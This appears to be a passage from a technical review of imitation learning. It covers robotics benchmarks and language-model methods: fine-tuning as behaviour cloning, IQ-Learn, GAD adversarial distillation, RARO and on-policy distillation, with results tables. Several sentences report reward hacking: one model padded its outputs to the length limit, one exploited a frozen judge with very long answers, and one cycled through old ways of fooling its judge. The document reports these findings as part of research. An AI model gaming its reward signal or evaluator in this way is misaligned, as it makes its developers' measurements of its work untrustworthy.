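The five tests differ in almost every condition that affects the result.

| Test | Expert data | Complete runs | Environment steps | Training runs | Cloning baseline |
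|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking bodies | 10 demonstrations | No, every 20th step | 50 million | 4 | Settings not reported |
| Table-top game | 80,000 to 5 million steps | Yes | About 5 million for GAIL | 5 per data size for cloning, 1 for GAIL | Tuned, with weight decay |
| Humanoid | 12 clips, one per policy | Yes | Up to 300 million | 5 per clip | None |
| Cars, nuPlan | Human driving logs | Yes | About 80 million for the fixed reward | Not given | Same network as the other methods |
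| Robot arm | 1,280 teacher runs | No, every 8th step | 6.1 million | 1 | None on the teacher's runs |

A ranking by final score does not account for the environment steps that cloning's rivals use. For example, on the maze tasks in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), SQIL trains for 2 million environment steps, while cloning uses none. None of the five tests compares regularised cloning on complete demonstrations with an equally well-tuned adversarial method. The table-top game comes closest, but its GAIL policy moved at up to five times the expert's maximum speed.

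Gaps in the recordings explain much of the difference in results between the walking bodies and the table-top game. On the walking bodies, DAIL could use its rollouts to infer what happened between the recorded steps, but the cloned policy could not. The game recordings had no such gaps, and cloning's remaining weakness was in positions the expert rarely visits. GAIL's rollouts could in principle have taught it to recover from those positions, but its training didn't work well enough to test that.

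The tests also measure different things. On the walking bodies, the score is the true return, so a learner can outscore the expert by behaving differently. On the humanoid, any departure from the clip counts as an error, even if the robot moves just as well. DAIL's Hopper policy would probably do badly on the humanoid's measure, because it earned far more than its expert and so is unlikely to move in the same way.

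## The same choice in language models, 2024 to 2026

Supervised fine-tuning is the most widely used form of behaviour cloning. To turn a general text predictor into an assistant, developers collect questions with good written answers and train the model to predict the answers.

### Fine-tuning as cloning

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In imitation learning terms, the token is the action, and the state is the text so far, including the question. A demonstration is one question with its expert answer, and the horizon is the answer's length in tokens. Fine-tuning minimises the sum of $-\ln\pi(a\mid s)$ over the expert's tokens. This is cloning with the log loss, the version for which Foster and colleagues proved their linear bound.

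Compounding errors are also a concern for language models. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues note in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that a fine-tuned model has to continue its own text, which can drift away from anything in the demonstrations.

The environment, however, is much simpler than a robot's. The next state is the old text with the new token added, so the dynamics are known and deterministic. The learner needs no simulator or world model, and a rollout requires only computation. The learner can also start from the middle of an expert answer by copying the text up to that point. This holds only within a single answer, because a user's reply or a software tool's output can't be predicted this way.

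A language model also only adds text, so it can correct a wrong token later but cannot return to the state before the mistake. Wulfmeier and colleagues tested how much this matters with a toy task in which moves went wrong 10% of the time. When the agent could return from a mistake, training with rollouts raised the success rate by more than 11% over training on demonstrations alone. When it could not, the difference was within the margin of error. A language model may therefore learn less about recovery from rollouts than a robot does.

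### Inverse reinforcement learning for text

Wulfmeier and colleagues adapted offline IQ-Learn, which adds a penalty on the implied reward to the cloning loss. For each expert token, their version minimises

$$-\ln\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\big[\ln\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma V(s')\big]^2 .$$

With $\lambda=0$ this is ordinary fine-tuning. A positive $\lambda$ ties the probability of each token to the value of the text that follows it. The method needs no separate judge, because the language model's raw scores for every possible next token serve as $Q$, and $V$ is calculated from them.

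They tested it on T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters and on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The gains in task performance were mostly small and were clearest in mathematics. The answers also became more varied. On English-to-German translation, with 285 million examples, fine-tuning scored 32.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. IQ-Learn without rollouts scored between 33.7 and 35.7, depending on $\lambda$.

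The table gives the time per training update in milliseconds. GAIL and the online version of IQ-Learn also have to generate text, which adds the time in the last row.

| | T5-base | T5-large | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 189 | 422 | 1,031 |
| IQ-Learn | 196 | 606 | 1,355 |
| GAIL | 451 | 1,064 | 1,410 |
| Generating one batch of text | 443 | 1,345 | 1,823 |

Offline IQ-Learn takes 4% to 44% longer per update than fine-tuning, while the online version takes at least three times as long. In a test on T5-base, the rollouts barely improved accuracy in mathematics but made the answers considerably more varied.

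GAIL was hard to stabilise on T5, where it had to start from a fine-tuned model, and harder on PaLM 2. One cause was the survival bias that Kostrikov and colleagues had found in simulated robots. A language model controls when its output ends, so if every token earns a positive reward, longer outputs earn more. When summarising news articles, the GAIL model often wrote until it reached the length limit, and its summaries got worse. Keeping a cloning term in the loss, as Jena and colleagues had done for walking tasks, largely fixed this.

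### Adversarial distillation from a teacher's text

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Many of the best teachers are commercial models that return only text. *SODA* (2026) describes fine-tuning on that text as the dominant approach in this setting. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) proposed an adversarial alternative, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*.

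The policy is the student. The judge, which plays the part of GAIL's discriminator, is a copy of the student with an extra output that gives a whole answer a single score $D$. After one pass through the data to fine-tune the student and give the judge a first round of training, each step works as follows:

1. The student writes eight answers to each question.
2. The judge scores them, and each score becomes a reward.
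3. An RL algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) makes the answers that scored above their group's average more likely and the others less likely.
4. The judge trains to score the teacher's stored answer $y_T$ above each student answer $y_S$, by minimising $-\ln\sigma(D(y_T)-D(y_S))$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$.

The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, which supplied answers to 200,000 questions from real chatbot users. To evaluate the students, GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each test question and graded both answers. Each score below is a model's share of the combined grade, so 50 means the model and GPT-4o received equal grades. The teacher scored 51.7, with an average answer of 329 tokens.

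| Student | Before | Fine-tuned | GAD | Tokens, fine-tuned | Tokens, GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 320 | 395 |

GAD beat fine-tuning by 0.5 to 1.6 points here, and by 1.1 to 1.9 on average on three other sets of questions. Human graders also preferred its answers. But the fine-tuned students imitated the teacher more closely in some respects. They matched its answer length, and the 14-billion-parameter student shared more of its short phrases. GAD's answers were up to a third longer than the teacher's, which may have raised their scores, since GPT-4o was told to reward detail, among other things. Length cannot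 explain the whole gain, though, because on one of the other question sets GAD raised the 7-billion-parameter student's score from 47.6 to 48.5 while its answers stayed about as long as before any distillation.

Several findings match earlier results with robots. Without early training for the judge, the student did no better than a fine-tuned one, much as GAIL with an untrained discriminator lost the benefit of starting from a cloned policy. When Ye and colleagues froze the judge, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens.

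GAD samples eight answers per question over two adversarial passes, for a total of about 3.2 million rollouts. At roughly 400 tokens each, that is about 1.3 billion environment steps, which would take a robot two years at 20 steps a second. Training the 14-billion-parameter student took about 30 hours on 16 H100 processors.

### Two repairs to GAD in 2026

GAD's advantage was less reliable in later tests. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, retrained two student models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and had three other models grade the answers. GAD's average lead over fine-tuning ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points, depending on the student and the grader.

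Their version draws half of the judge's training data from a buffer of recent student answers. The student still learns only from fresh answers, as in the robot systems that reuse old data only for the discriminator. Comparing the teacher with a mixture of past students biases the judge's scores but makes them fluctuate less. The change added 1.0 to 2.0 points to GAD's average with the same amount of training for the judge.

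Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, found a mismatch between how the judge is trained and how GRPO uses its scores. The judge learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, but GRPO uses only the differences between the scores of the student's own answers, divided by their standard deviation. If four answers score 1, 2, 2 and 3, GRPO turns the scores into −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Scores of 1.99, 2.00, 2.00 and 2.01 give practically the same result, although the differences may be noise. In about 8.5% of GAD's groups, the spread of scores was below 15% of the overall spread.

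The remedy trains the judge so that each group's scores roughly follow a bell curve, then enlarges the bigger differences before GRPO uses them. For a Qwen student with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuning scored 47.1, GAD 48.4 and the new method 50.2. For a Llama student with 1 billion, GAD scored 42.6, below fine-tuning's 43.0, and the new method scored 44.7. The Qwen student's 1,500 adversarial steps took about 62 seconds each, or about 26 hours in total, on eight A100 processors.

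### Learning to reason from answers alone

Models that solve hard problems usually write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers mostly train this skill with RL and a program that checks the final answer. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) aimed to train it without the checker, using expert answers that don't include any reasoning.

This resembles learning from a thinned demonstration, because the expert's record omits the steps the learner most needs. To fill them in, cloning would have to sum the probability of the answer over every possible line of reasoning, which is impractical. With rollouts, the learner can try lines of reasoning and keep those that lead to expert-like answers.

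In RARO, one language model acts as both policy and judge. The policy reasons about a question and answers it. The judge receives this answer and the expert's, unlabeled, reasons about them, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. In the mathematical tasks, the judge's reward is 1 for picking correctly and 0.55 for a tie, so picking gives a higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 55%. The policy's reward is 1 if the judge mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie. The tie option lets a policy as good as the expert receive a steady reward instead of one that depends on the judge's guesses. GRPO trains both roles together, and half of the judge's examples come from a buffer of all past answers.

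Cai and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models and three data sets: 131,000 puzzles that ask for an expression equal to 24 (Countdown), 103,000 mathematics problems (DeepMath), and 40,000 published poems with matching prompts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers or, for poetry, how often GPT-5 chose the model's poem over the human one.

| Task and parameters | Before | Fine-tuned | RARO | RL with a checker |
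|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.4 | 39.0 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | none |

The gains over fine-tuning are large. But in mathematics the expert's demonstration is often just a short, correct answer, so judging a tie is close to checking that two answers match. Poetry is a cleaner test of learning without a checker, and there the rewards oscillated during training. Cai and colleagues also chose the final version of each model by its score on separate validation questions, using the checker or GPT-5, so the procedure as a whole still relied on rewards.

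Without the judge's memory buffer, the policy cycled through old ways of fooling the judge, which it could no longer detect, and accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as fine-tuning. Fine-tuning ran on 8 H100 processors, while RARO needed 16, or 32 for the largest model. Each RARO step took 15% to 32% longer than a step of RL with a checker, and RARO needed more steps.

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) takes the same approach but uses a finer-grained reward, the judge's probability that an answer is the reference answer. It also uses no checker or expert reasoning.

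### When the teacher grades every token

If the teacher's probabilities are available, the student can learn from its own text without a judge. It writes an answer $y$, and the teacher gives the probability $p_T$ that it would have assigned to each token. Training then reduces the average, over the student's answers, of

$$\sum_t\big[\ln\pi(y_t\mid s_t)-\ln p_T(y_t\mid s_t)\big],$$

which is a reverse KL divergence. A token that the student chose with probability 0.5 and the teacher would have chosen with probability 0.01 adds 3.9 to this sum.

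Researchers usually call this on-policy distillation, and it belongs with DAgger rather than GAIL. Each token is an expert query in a state the student reached, and the teacher's reply contains more information than a single recommended action. The teacher therefore has to be available throughout training, and a 400-token answer takes 400 queries. The student must also normally divide text into tokens the same way the teacher does. Cui and colleagues describe a variant in which a text-only teacher repeatedly grades the student's answers in words. These grades are also expert queries and are expensive to run. GAD needs only answers the teacher wrote beforehand.

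Querying the expert has some theoretical support. Viano and colleagues proved that, for chains of reasoning, OVI's expert queries can replace an intractable search over whole answers with separate updates for each token. The practical value of these queries is harder to judge, because the tests of GAD and its two successors did not include a student trained on the teacher's probabilities.

### Fewer demonstrations or more computation

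The best evidence that any of these methods needs fewer demonstrations is for IQ-Learn, the simplest of them. Wulfmeier and colleagues trained T5-base on subsets of a mathematics set and a news-summary set. IQ-Learn beat fine-tuning at every size, and they report larger gains on smaller data sets. On the smallest summary sets, fine-tuning overfitted and got worse as training went on, while IQ-Learn did not. Adding a bonus for varied tokens did not fix this, but stopping early would have avoided at least the decline. Given the 2022 retest of cloning on walking bodies, it seems necessary to compare IQ-Learn with carefully regularised fine-tuning before crediting its penalty with the whole difference.

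The evidence suggests that the adversarial methods make better use of computation. Ye and colleagues did not repeat their test with fewer than 200,000 answers. Fine-tuning on all 200,000 had raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student's score by only half a point, so a shortage of demonstrations probably wasn't what limited it. A small student may be unable to copy its teacher fully, in which case it matters which parts it copies. In a toy test, Ye and colleagues trained a student whose distribution had one peak to imitate a teacher whose distribution had several. Fine-tuning spread the student's probability over all the peaks, while GAD concentrated it on a part that the student could reproduce.

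RARO's gains depend on computation even after training. On Countdown, a fine-tuned model scored 40.7% regardless of its token limit. RARO scored only 33.1% with a limit of 256 tokens, matched the fine-tuned model at 512, and reached 61.3% at 4,096. On DeepMath, having the trained judge pick the best of 16 answers raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 57.8% to 68.4%. These gains required no additional demonstrations, but they don't show that 10,000 demonstrations would have worked as well as 100,000.

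Examples are still needed even when a checker can verify that answers are correct. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a checker with a discriminator trained on human demonstrations, so that answers are both correct and human in style. The method assumes a moderate number of demonstrations, and the paper leaves learning from only a few to future work.
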